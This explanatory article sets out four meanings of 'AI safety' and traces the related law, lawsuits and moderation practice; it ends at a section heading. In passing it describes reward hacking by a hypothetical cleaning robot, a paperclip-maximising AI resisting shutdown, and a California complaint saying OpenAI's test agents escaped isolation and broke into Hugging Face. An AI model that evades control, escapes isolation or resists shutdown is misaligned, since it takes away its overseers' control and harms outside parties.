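# What "AI safety" means: product safety, content moderation, fairness and catastrophic risk

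## One phrase, four kinds of work

"AI safety" commonly refers to work to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Governments, companies, university laboratories and newspapers all use the phrase, often for different kinds of work, and it has at least four current meanings. *Product safety* is the law and engineering practice meant to keep goods from injuring people or damaging property, including liability when they do. *Content safety* controls what an AI system says or shows. It grew out of the work of the "trust and safety" teams that moderate online platforms. *Fairness work*, which many of its practitioners call responsible AI or AI ethics, aims to keep AI systems from treating groups of people unjustly. *Catastrophic-risk safety* aims to prevent the most capable systems from causing mass casualties or escaping human control. It includes work on existential risk, which is the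 risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

An engineer who tests self-driving cars and a biologist who checks whether a chatbot could help a terrorist both work on AI safety, but they may have no tests, rulebooks or regulators in common.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

Engineering has the oldest and most settled of these vocabularies. ISO/IEC (1990), two international standards bodies, defined the basic terms in a guide for their own committees. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is physical injury or damage to health or property. Risk combines how often a hazard is likely to cause harm with how severe that harm would be. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, a broken hip is a harm, and the risk depends on how many people cross the floor and how badly they tend to fall.

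Analysts often calculate risk as probability times severity. By that measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death equals a one-in-a-billion chance of a million deaths, since both come to 0.001 expected deaths. The calculation doesn't show whether a society should accept the two risks on the same terms.

According to *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025), the dominant definition in industry is that a system is safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. The definition allows some risk because, as ISO/IEC state, "There can be no absolute safety." Applying it means measuring the risk and judging whether it is acceptable. Engineers base that value judgment on existing good practice, and it varies by industry and setting, so a machine can be safe in a fenced-off factory cell and unsafe in a school.

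The definition limits which harms count. Safety engineers have traditionally worried about death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury such as trauma. They also study how badly designed cockpit displays strain pilots, because overloaded pilots make mistakes. An insult or an unfairly refused loan falls outside the definition, or at most at its edge. Even within engineering, the range of harms that count has changed a little. The 1990 definition of harm covered health and property but not the environment.

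The AI field could have used that guide's advice on the word "safety". ISO/IEC recommended "protective helmet" over "safety helmet" because people tend to read "safety" as a guarantee that nothing can go wrong.

### A name for a small field

A different group of people made "AI safety" a familiar phrase. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the field to a few writers of the 2000s who worried about machines far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and wrote about how to build a "Friendly AI", one that would act benevolently toward humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. His best-known illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, including its inhabitants, into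 a paperclip factory, and it resists anyone who tries to switch it off because that would stop it from making paperclips. The disaster happens because the system pursues exactly the goal its makers gave it, not because it malfunctions.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says he coined "AI safety" in 2010 as shorthand for "artificial intelligence safety engineering". Until then, the usual names were "machine ethics" and "Friendly AI". *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) makes this claim but acknowledges that somebody may have used the phrase informally before, and it cites a 1995 journal article with "Safe AI" in its title. It estimates that only about 100 people in the world were fully immersed in the subject in 2016.

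Their paper also lists AI failures, including a factory robot that killed a man, photo software that labeled black people as gorillas, a program for predicting which offenders would commit new crimes that turned out to be racist, and a Twitter chatbot that became abusive. The list thus grouped problems of product safety, fairness and content safety under AI safety six years before ChatGPT. But Yampolskiy and Spellchecker treated these cases as warnings of something worse, writing that hurt feelings would be the least of anyone's concerns once machines had general intelligence.

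They also set a goal of zero failures, because a single failure of a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. They themselves called this goal unachievable. Safety engineering usually works differently, and an engineer who builds bridges asks how much risk is acceptable. That question is much harder to interpret when the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to judge the answer.

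### "Concrete Problems" and the bid for respectability

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the worry to a wide audience in 2014, while neural networks were improving fast, and money and researchers followed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was the paper that did most to turn the subject into ordinary computer science. It covers "accidents", cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the system produced harmful, unexpected results. It sorts them by where in the design process things went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example throughout.

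The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for speed will knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its vision (reward hacking). Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often. A robot that should throw away candy wrappers but keep lost cellphones can't ask the staff about every object (scalable oversight). The other two problems come from learning. A robot experimenting with mopping strategies shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift, where distributional shift means a change between the conditions of training and those of use).

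The paper's tone was deliberate. *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), which announced the paper, described earlier discussion as mostly "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper argued that people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence. In a podcast that August, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, explained that he saw a "middle space" between a scattered technical literature and the far-future writing of Bostrom and Yudkowsky (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*).

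Amodei and colleagues set aside fairness, privacy and security as work that they supported but were not doing. But when Amodei told Conn's listeners how he had become interested in safety, he talked about speech recognizers that work well for unaccented American speakers and terribly for people with accents, and about photo software that had labeled people of color as gorillas. Fairness researchers would have considered both examples part of their field. The definition of an accident also depends on what the designer wanted, so it leaves out harm that a user causes on purpose and harm from a system that does just what its designer intended. *Concrete Problems* still became a standard reference, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of its definitions with real cases to look for what they missed.

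David Krueger, a researcher in the community that worries about extinction, has described the whole broadening of the term as a bid for legitimacy. On his account, that community took up "AI safety" around 2015 because the phrase also covered problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which no one could dismiss as science fiction. This fits Olah's remark about speculation, but it is one participant's recollection. Amodei gives a plainer motive, that he had watched real systems fail in unpredictable ways and wanted the research on such failures in one place. The paper had six authors, so both motives could easily have played a part.

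### New names for the original worry

The broad name "AI safety" attracted allies, but it left people who cared mainly about extinction without a word for their own work. Some of them coined new terms. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, separated "existential safety" from safety in general and from ethics. In their scheme, a self-driving car that might kill its passenger was a safety problem. Unfairness was an ethics problem, and people did "not often" count it as AI safety because it usually involves no direct risk to anyone's body or property. Neither problem was existential, and they wrote that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk. The connection was to future systems: a technique that keeps cars safe might also work on far more powerful AI, or it might fail there and give false comfort. Critch has also pushed for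 "x-safety" to replace "long-term AI safety", which implies that the danger is far off.

The other new name was "alignment". A contributor to the online discussion *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?* traces it to a November 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and says it caught on in 2018, when a newsletter and a web forum adopted it. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned when it behaves according to the values of some particular person, institution or group. This is narrower than safety, because a system perfectly aligned with a murderer would be extremely unsafe.

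These distinctions mattered mostly to insiders. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described AI safety as a young community that had formed around the fear of AI endangering humanity and had no independent conference.

### After ChatGPT

Nerlich (2024), in *AI safety*, searched the news database Nexis and found that English-language coverage of "AI safety" rose sharply soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Article counts don't show what reporters meant by the phrase. Nerlich looked for a definition as a member of the public, found many "AI safeties" in medicine, finance, transport and elsewhere, and thought that none of this was like seatbelts in cars. A parachute maker can design for one use, but the maker of a language model has to consider every purpose a customer might have, from writing a kind letter to writing a blackmail note.

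By June 2024, according to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, the phrase meant different things depending on who was speaking. The article describes a sequence of concerns, from fear of extinction to alarm about biased algorithms and then to chatbots that repeat the internet's lies and hatreds, which companies tried to contain with "guardrails" (training, instructions and filters that stop a model from producing certain outputs). The real order was messier, as the 2016 list of failures shows. But people had long used AI in spam filters and machine translation without thinking much about its safety, whereas anyone could ask a chatbot a question and see what it would or wouldn't say. Meanwhile, official documents were grouping all of these concerns under one heading. Psychologists call this sort of gradual stretching of a harm-related word "concept creep".

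The table sets the four meanings side by side. It simplifies, since a single team or law can serve several of them.

| | Product safety | Content safety | Fairness work | Catastrophic-risk safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm feared** | Injury, death, damage to property | Hateful, sexual, false or dangerous output | Worse treatment or worse service for a group | Mass casualties, loss of human control |
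| **Who suffers it** | Users and bystanders | Readers, and the people the output targets | Members of the group, often without knowing it | Potentially everyone, including people who never used the system |
| **Who sets the standard** | Legislatures, courts, standards bodies | Mostly the company, through its usage rules | Anti-discrimination law, regulators, researchers | Mostly the developers, with government institutes and some recent laws |
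| **How people test for it** | Hazard analysis, failure testing | Forbidden requests, by hand or in bulk | Comparison of errors and outcomes between groups | Tests of dangerous abilities and of attempts to evade control |
| **What happens on failure** | Recall, lawsuit, damages | Retraining, a new filter, a public apology | Discrimination claim, redesign, withdrawal | Delayed or restricted release; after a catastrophe, possibly no remedy |

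### One chatbot, four verdicts

A hypothetical chatbot fails in four ways in one month. A fifteen-year-old writes that he wants to hurt himself, and the chatbot encourages him. Another user asks for a tirade against an ethnic minority, and the chatbot writes one. People who write in a regional dialect receive wrong answers noticeably more often than those who write in the standard language. A user with some training in biology gets more help toward making a dangerous pathogen than a textbook would give.

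A product-safety engineer would start with the boy, because his case involves a physical injury and a foreseeable user, and the terms hazard, harm and risk clearly apply. The engineer would not count the tirade as a safety problem, because it causes no physical injury or property damage. The same goes for the dialect problem, unless one of the wrong answers concerns the dose of a drug. The pathogen is harder to classify. The feared harm is physical, but it would come about through a stranger's deliberate crime, it would fall on people who had never heard of the product, and it may never happen.

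A content moderator would object to three of the four conversations, since a company can forbid hate speech, weapons advice and encouragement of self-harm. A moderator who looks at one conversation at a time would miss the dialect failure, because each answer is polite and the fault shows only in the averages. Moderation also has trouble accounting for how much harm each failure could cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe current practice, in which a safety evaluation of a language model might test for hate speech or for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. If such a test contains 1,000 forbidden requests and the chatbot refuses 990 of them, it scores 99 percent whether the other ten produced slurs or usable steps toward an epidemic.

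A fairness auditor would catch the dialect failure at once, and would object to the tirade because it attacks a group. The other two conversations would pass if the chatbot were equally dangerous to teenagers of every background and gave the same help to anyone planning a poisoning. No sensible auditor would take that to mean the chatbot is safe overall, because a comparison between groups can only detect differences in how they are treated.

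The dialect case is also an example of what *Concrete Problems* calls distributional shift, because the chatbot learned mostly from one kind of writing and then had to handle another. Engineers might fix it by making the chatbot decline to answer whenever the input looks unfamiliar. That would end the silent mistakes, but the dialect's speakers would get fewer answers than everyone else, which was the auditor's original complaint.

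Someone who evaluates catastrophic risk would object to the pathogen case and might pass everything else, the boy included, because one injury or even one death is far below the threshold. The self-harm conversation could still interest such an evaluator if the developers had trained the chatbot never to do this, because its failure would be evidence of how well they control what they have built. The chance that this particular user ever releases a pathogen may be tiny, but the possible death toll is large enough that the evaluator would still refuse to call the chatbot safe. Makers of cars and ladders have established good practice to follow, but there is none for deciding how tiny the chance of such a release would have to be.

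## Safety as the law of defective products

Makers of products such as cars and ladders have established safety practices to follow. Engineers analyze and test a product before it goes on sale, and afterwards the manufacturer has to monitor it and may face recalls and lawsuits. The European Union is extending these requirements to AI, both before and after sale. The United States has no comparable federal law for AI, so AI product safety there depends mostly on lawsuits.

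### Before the sale

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell an elevator whose door uses a camera to tell whether someone is standing in the doorway. Its engineers begin by describing how people will use the elevator, including unintended but predictable uses, such as a child sticking out a foot to hold the door. They then list the hazards, mainly the door closing on a person, and estimate how often each will hurt someone and how badly.

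The estimate can be simple arithmetic. Say the camera misses one person in 10,000, and a backup light beam across the doorway misses one in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss a person once in every 10 million times the door starts to close on somebody. If that happens 200 times a day, or 73,000 times a year, an elevator would hit a person about once in 137 years. A manufacturer with 10,000 elevators in service should expect about 73 hits a year. But the two may not fail independently. If a single electrical fault disables both once in every 100,000 times the door starts to close on somebody, the manufacturer should expect about 7,400 hits a year.

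Engineers reduce the risk in a set order. They first try to remove the hazard from the design, for example by using a motor too weak for the door to do more than bruise someone. Then they add protective devices such as the second sensor. They add a warning sign last, for whatever risk remains, because it works only if people read it.

Technical standards set how much risk is acceptable, so each manufacturer doesn't have to argue the question separately. For example, a committee agrees on the maximum force with which a door may close and how to measure it. In the EU, the European standards bodies write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request, and a product that meets one is legally presumed to meet the law's requirements too. Manufacturers of simple goods then check the product themselves, a step called conformity assessment, while elevators and many medical devices need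 an independent inspection body. Finally, the manufacturer signs a declaration and applies the CE marking, the two letters on the back of most European electronics. The marking is the manufacturer's own claim to have met the rules, though many shoppers mistake it for an official seal of quality.

A camera system trained on photographs is harder to check than a light beam, because distributional shift can raise its error rate far above one in 10,000 for someone in a wheelchair or a dark coat.

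### After the sale

Once the elevator is in use, the manufacturer must collect complaints and accident reports and tell the authorities about serious ones. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the manufacturer or a regulator can recall it. A software recall may not require returning the product. In November 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars after one dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street, and fixed the fault with an update.

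The EU has been tightening these later duties. Its General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer products that have no specific safety law of their own, and it lists a product's ability to learn and predict among the factors for judging its safety. The regulation has applied since December 13, 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Germany aligns product safety law with EU GPSR* (2026), and a revised German law gave inspectors more powers to enforce it from February 2026. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws in connected products and software. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to give an early warning of a flaw that attackers are exploiting and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

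### The AI Act as product regulation

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official page on the EU's main AI law, describes the law as the first legal framework on AI. Much of the law's structure comes from older laws on toys, elevators and medical devices. The Act bans a few practices outright and puts most of its detailed duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside inspection. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property, so the elevator camera would qualify. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list that includes screening job applicants, scoring credit and grading students.

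The supplier of a high-risk system has roughly the same duties as the elevator manufacturer. It must analyze and reduce risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, document the design, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which the supplier may carry out itself for most of the listed purposes. The supplier also applies the CE marking, digitally if there is no physical object to mark. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

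This procedure suits the elevator camera better than the hiring filter. An engineer can measure a door's closing force in newtons, and a committee can set a limit. Nobody has a comparable unit for deciding how many qualified applicants a filter may wrongly reject, or from which groups. Because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, it applies product safety procedures to some fairness work, and a program that can't physically injure anyone gets the same marking as physical products such as toasters.

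The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay because the standards bodies were late, which would have left companies without an agreed way to show that they met the duties.

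### Software becomes a product

Liability law can apply to a general-purpose chatbot that teenagers confide in, even though that use alone does not make the chatbot high-risk under the AI Act. A 1985 EU directive made manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they had been careful, but its drafters had physical goods in mind, and lawyers argued for decades over whether it covered software. The replacement directive, in the Council of the EU's final text, explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the position of app and AI tool sellers to that of a kettle manufacturer, and thinks the change matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does.

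Under the new rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect. The boy who hurt himself after the hypothetical chatbot encouraged him would have a plausible claim, because a court must consider the foreseeable ways people, including children, will use a product. The company could not avoid liability by pointing to a warning, because under the directive a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If the user who wanted a pathogen released one, the families of people it killed could also claim. They would have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that its help contributed to the deaths, but the user's crime would not reduce what the company owed.

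The speaker of the regional dialect would get nothing for being served worse than other people, and neither would the minority that the tirade insulted. The directive compensates only death and personal injury (including medically recognised damage to psychological health), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination and violations of privacy do not count on their own, though other laws may cover them. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) recommend a similar boundary for safety engineering as a whole. They would add psychological harm to the traditional physical kinds, partly because of what happened with social media. They would leave out "systemic" harms, where AI reinforces wider injustices, because they see no practical way for current safety methods to handle them.

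A defect inside a neural network can be hard to prove. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways. Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must presume the same if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The directive gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption based on safety requirements is less useful for now, because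 the delayed duties in the AI Act cannot be breached until they apply.

A ladder manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the fault arose after the ladder left the factory. An AI company mostly can't, because it remains liable for software and updates within its control, and for behavior that a system learns later. It does have the "development risk" defense, which protects a manufacturer if the best scientific knowledge available anywhere could not have revealed the defect. Neural networks often surprise their developers, but that surprise is not enough for the defense, because the test is what anybody could have discovered. Leading developers and outside researchers publish long accounts of how models misbehave, and a company would have trouble calling a failure undiscoverable if its own launch documents had described it.

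The European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*, gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for national laws, and the rules cover products that go on the market after that date. Governments have moved at very different speeds. *Transposition Time Updates*, from the law firm CMS, reported the first adoption by a member state only around New Year. Germany's parliament first debated a bill in March that would take effect on the deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026). On December 1, Nicolas (2026) told German readers in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules for apps and AI would start on the 9th. Januschewsky complained that Austria's government had not even sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. The delay matters to anyone injured there, because a directive binds governments and an individual can't use it directly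 against a private company.

### What a safer design is worth

American product liability is mostly state law, made largely by judges. A plaintiff can usually sue under strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective, or negligence, which depends on whether the company was careless. In software cases the alleged defect is nearly always in the design or the warnings, because every copy is the same and there are no individual faulty units. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit over ChatGPT, follows the usual pattern of pleading design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence.

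Failure to warn means the company did not tell users about a danger that it could foresee and they probably couldn't. A design defect is harder to judge, since any product could be safer at some price. Many courts use a *risk-utility test*, which compares the danger of the design with the cost of a better one. The best-known formula for such a comparison comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. Strictly, B should be compared with only the part of the expected loss that the precaution would remove.

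The test might work like this for a chatbot with 10 million teenage users. Suppose ten of them each year suffer a serious injury to which the chatbot contributed. A plaintiff's expert proposes a design that recognizes a crisis, ends the conversation and connects the user with a trained person, and estimates that it would prevent six of the ten injuries. If each injury represents a loss of $5 million, the design avoids $30 million of harm a year. Building and staffing it costs $8 million. It also interrupts 400,000 harmless conversations, such as those of students writing about *Romeo and Juliet*, which adds $4 million if each interruption is valued at $10. The total burden is $12 million, less than the harm it avoids, so leaving the feature out was a defect. The burden and the harm avoided are equal at 2.4 injuries prevented, so if the design would prevent only two, the company wins.

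In a real trial, both sides would dispute all of these numbers, especially the share of injuries that the chatbot caused. It also matters who has to prove them. Many of the ChatGPT cases are in California, where the state Supreme Court ruled on this question in a 1978 case about a forklift-like loader. It held that once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A California plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

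Jurors sometimes find the cost-benefit calculation itself offensive. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could burst into flames in a rear-end collision. In a 1978 trial over the car, jurors heard that Ford had passed up cheap fixes, and they awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

### The chatbot cases

Before a court can apply any of these tests, it has to decide that a chatbot is a product. Courts have traditionally treated objects, but not ideas, as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected the claims of two people who had picked and eaten deadly mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia. It held that the physical book was a product but the information in it was not, and it feared that strict liability for words would make authors afraid to write. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products because pilots use them more like a compass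 than like a book. A chatbot that talks a user through a crisis resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major test. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with fictional characters on the app Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's maker and Google in federal court in Florida. The defendants argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of a proper age check, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

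That ruling was narrower than many headlines suggested. At that early stage, the judge had to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims were true. The ruling binds no other court, and it left the speech question open. No higher court will answer that question in this case, because Garcia and several other families agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters.

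Design may also be hard to separate from expression. A missing age check is clearly design, and a particular sentence of encouragement looks like expression. A chatbot's habit of agreeing with whatever a user says is harder to classify, because it comes from training but a company can change it only by changing what the chatbot is likely to say. If that habit legally counts as design, product liability becomes a form of content safety.

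*Raine v. OpenAI* raises this problem. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. They argue that a safer design was available, since ChatGPT refused some other requests outright, such as those for copyrighted text. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he got around its safeguards in breach of its terms of use, and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case seems to have reached neither a verdict nor a settlement by early December 2026.

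Many similar suits have followed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes one from November 2025, in which the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT after an upgrade to the model GPT-4o. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court put twelve cases under joint management in February 2026. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that private plaintiffs filed four more suits in the same city on October 14, which their lawyers expect to join the others. These claims are still unproven, and the numbers needed for the risk-utility test, above all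 how many of these people would have come to harm without a chatbot, will have to come out at trial.

### From customers to the public

State governments also sued in 2026. On June 1, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the complaint as treating ChatGPT as a defective product. The complaint combines strict liability and negligence with claims of deception and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

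Eight more states, from Arizona to West Virginia, sued on October 14. Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they weren't. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' evidence includes the age rating of 12 or 13 and over that OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research. The complaints also cover suicide, bad medical advice, poor tax advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes. The lawsuits make the vagueness of "safety" a practical problem for OpenAI. A company may use the word to mean research on superintelligence, while a parent takes it to mean that the app is fine for a twelve-year-old. ISO/IEC warned in 1990 that people hear the word as a guarantee, and consumer-protection law generally judges a claim by what a reasonable customer would take it to mean.

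California's suit of November 16 goes furthest from ordinary product liability. It concerns experimental models that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, when agents running on them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack entirely foreseeable. It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during experiments, missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its models bypassed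 their isolation. It says it is adding stricter isolation and monitoring, and that the July incident did not affect its customers' data.

The complaint contains no product-liability claim. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that covers interference with rights a whole community shares. States have used it against polluted rivers and blocked roads. Neither claim requires an injured customer. The penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If the court instead counted each Californian misled by a false assurance, a million people would bring the total to $5 billion. The state also wants any profits from the alleged violations and, probably more important, a court order controlling how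 OpenAI tests its models.

Europe's new directive would have been poorly suited to this case. It compensates only natural persons, which excludes a company like Hugging Face, and it does not cover property used exclusively for work. A developer may also escape liability by proving that it never placed the model on the market or put it into service. This gap came up in the European Parliament in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak called for a liability act that covers testing and development as well as finished products. Socialists wanted to revive a separate AI liability directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. Arba Kokalari, of the center-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. The AI Act sets duties and fines, but an injured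 person still has to find a legal basis for compensation elsewhere.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has begun to examine the same events. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations, and wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Curi (2026) broke the story in *Scoop*, and an FTC spokesperson confirmed it to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law. The law it enforces bans deceptive and unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Like the risk-utility test, this standard weighs injury against benefits. A first violation usually leads to a binding order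 instead of a fine.

### Paying after the harm

Critics of relying on liability point out that it applies only after someone is hurt, and that somebody must notice the injury, trace it to a product and sue. The standard reply is that a company which expects to pay for harm will prevent it. In the example of the teenage users, a company that knew it would owe $30 million a year for preventable injuries would spend the $12 million without a regulator telling it to. It also knows its product better than a regulator does.

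The reply depends on victims suing and winning. If only one in four does, the company expects to pay $7.5 million, and leaving out the safer design becomes the cheaper choice. This is the usual economic argument for punitive damages, which in this case would have to bring the total award to four times the actual loss. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared liability in general with safety rules that apply in advance. Liability works well when companies understand the risks better than the government does, but rules do better when companies are likely to escape suit or can't pay for the harm they cause.

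Insurance can make up for part of this. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect the product first, and a company that takes fewer precautions pays higher premiums before anyone is hurt. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to look for the cracks that caused explosions. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and they have few for AI. In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley, sought regulators' permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The new EU directive requires the Commission to report on whether product-liability insurance is available, but the first report isn't due until 2030.

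The objection is strongest for catastrophic risk. If each death counts as a loss of $5 million, a model that might help someone kill a million people puts $5 trillion at stake. At a probability of one in a million per year, the expected loss is $5 million, and a safeguard costing $50 million would be wasteful. At one in 10,000, the expected loss is $500 million, and the same safeguard would be compulsory. Nobody has the accident records needed to tell which probability is right. Even if the higher probability were certain to be right, a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than $100 billion, so it would value its own expected loss at $10 million and leave the safeguard out.

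The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in 2024. When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster that didn't happen, and developers would have to carry insurance. The company would then pay before a disaster that could destroy it or leave no one to sue. But a jury would have to decide how likely the disaster had been, and nobody can yet measure that probability.

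## Safety as control of what systems say

Most of the chatbot lawsuits are about what the chatbot said to someone. For more than twenty years before ChatGPT, internet companies had dealt with what people say and do to one another online, work they called "trust and safety". AI companies adopted many of its methods, as well as the word "safety".

### From auctions to social media

The name "trust and safety" comes from online shopping. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, trace it to a 1999 press release in which the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program". The program included customer support and easy access to escrow, where a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. "Trust" meant users' trust in each other and in eBay, and "safety" meant the users' safety. In 2002 eBay put a former federal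 prosecutor in charge of a "Rules, Trust and Safety" team, which looked for fraud before any money changed hands.

eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, had wanted the users to police one another. Meg Whitman, who ran the company as it grew into a multinational, wanted a "well-lit marketplace" with central rules. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, argues that the new department reconciled the two ideas by presenting the company's control over users as protection for them, and that other large platforms later copied it. If Guarna is right, people were using "safety" to justify a company's authority long before anyone applied the word to a chatbot.

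The early teams mostly fought fraud, spam and malware. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, social media changed the job in the mid-2000s because users were publishing enormous amounts of their own material and somebody had to write rules for it. Those rules are harder to agree on than rules against fraud. A buyer who pays for a camera and receives an empty box has clearly lost money, but people disagree about whether an insulting post does enough harm to justify deleting it.

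The work also differs from product safety in what counts as a failure. Cryst and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that delivers a threat against someone's family. The app has no defect, since its purpose is to deliver messages, and the harm comes from the person using it.

### How a platform moderates

Moderation starts with a written policy. "No hate speech" is too vague for thousands of moderators to apply consistently, so a platform has to specify in its internal rules which groups it protects, which statements count as attacks, and whether a user may quote a slur to condemn it.

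Ofcom, the British communications regulator, divides content moderation into steps. When a user uploads something, software first compares it with databases of known forbidden material, such as images of child sexual abuse that the police have already identified. It usually compares digital fingerprints, so nobody has to look at the pictures again. Anything that doesn't match goes online, typically within seconds. The platform then continues to look for violations using reports from users and outside organizations, as well as classifiers, which are programs that estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. A reviewer decides whether to remove the item, and if it is removed, the user may appeal and get it restored.

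The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *What Is Content Moderation?* lists several possible results besides deletion: labels, reduced visibility, loss of advertising income, suspension, bans and referral to the police. A platform can therefore leave a doubtful post up but show it to fewer people, though the author may never find out.

### The same practice inside a chatbot

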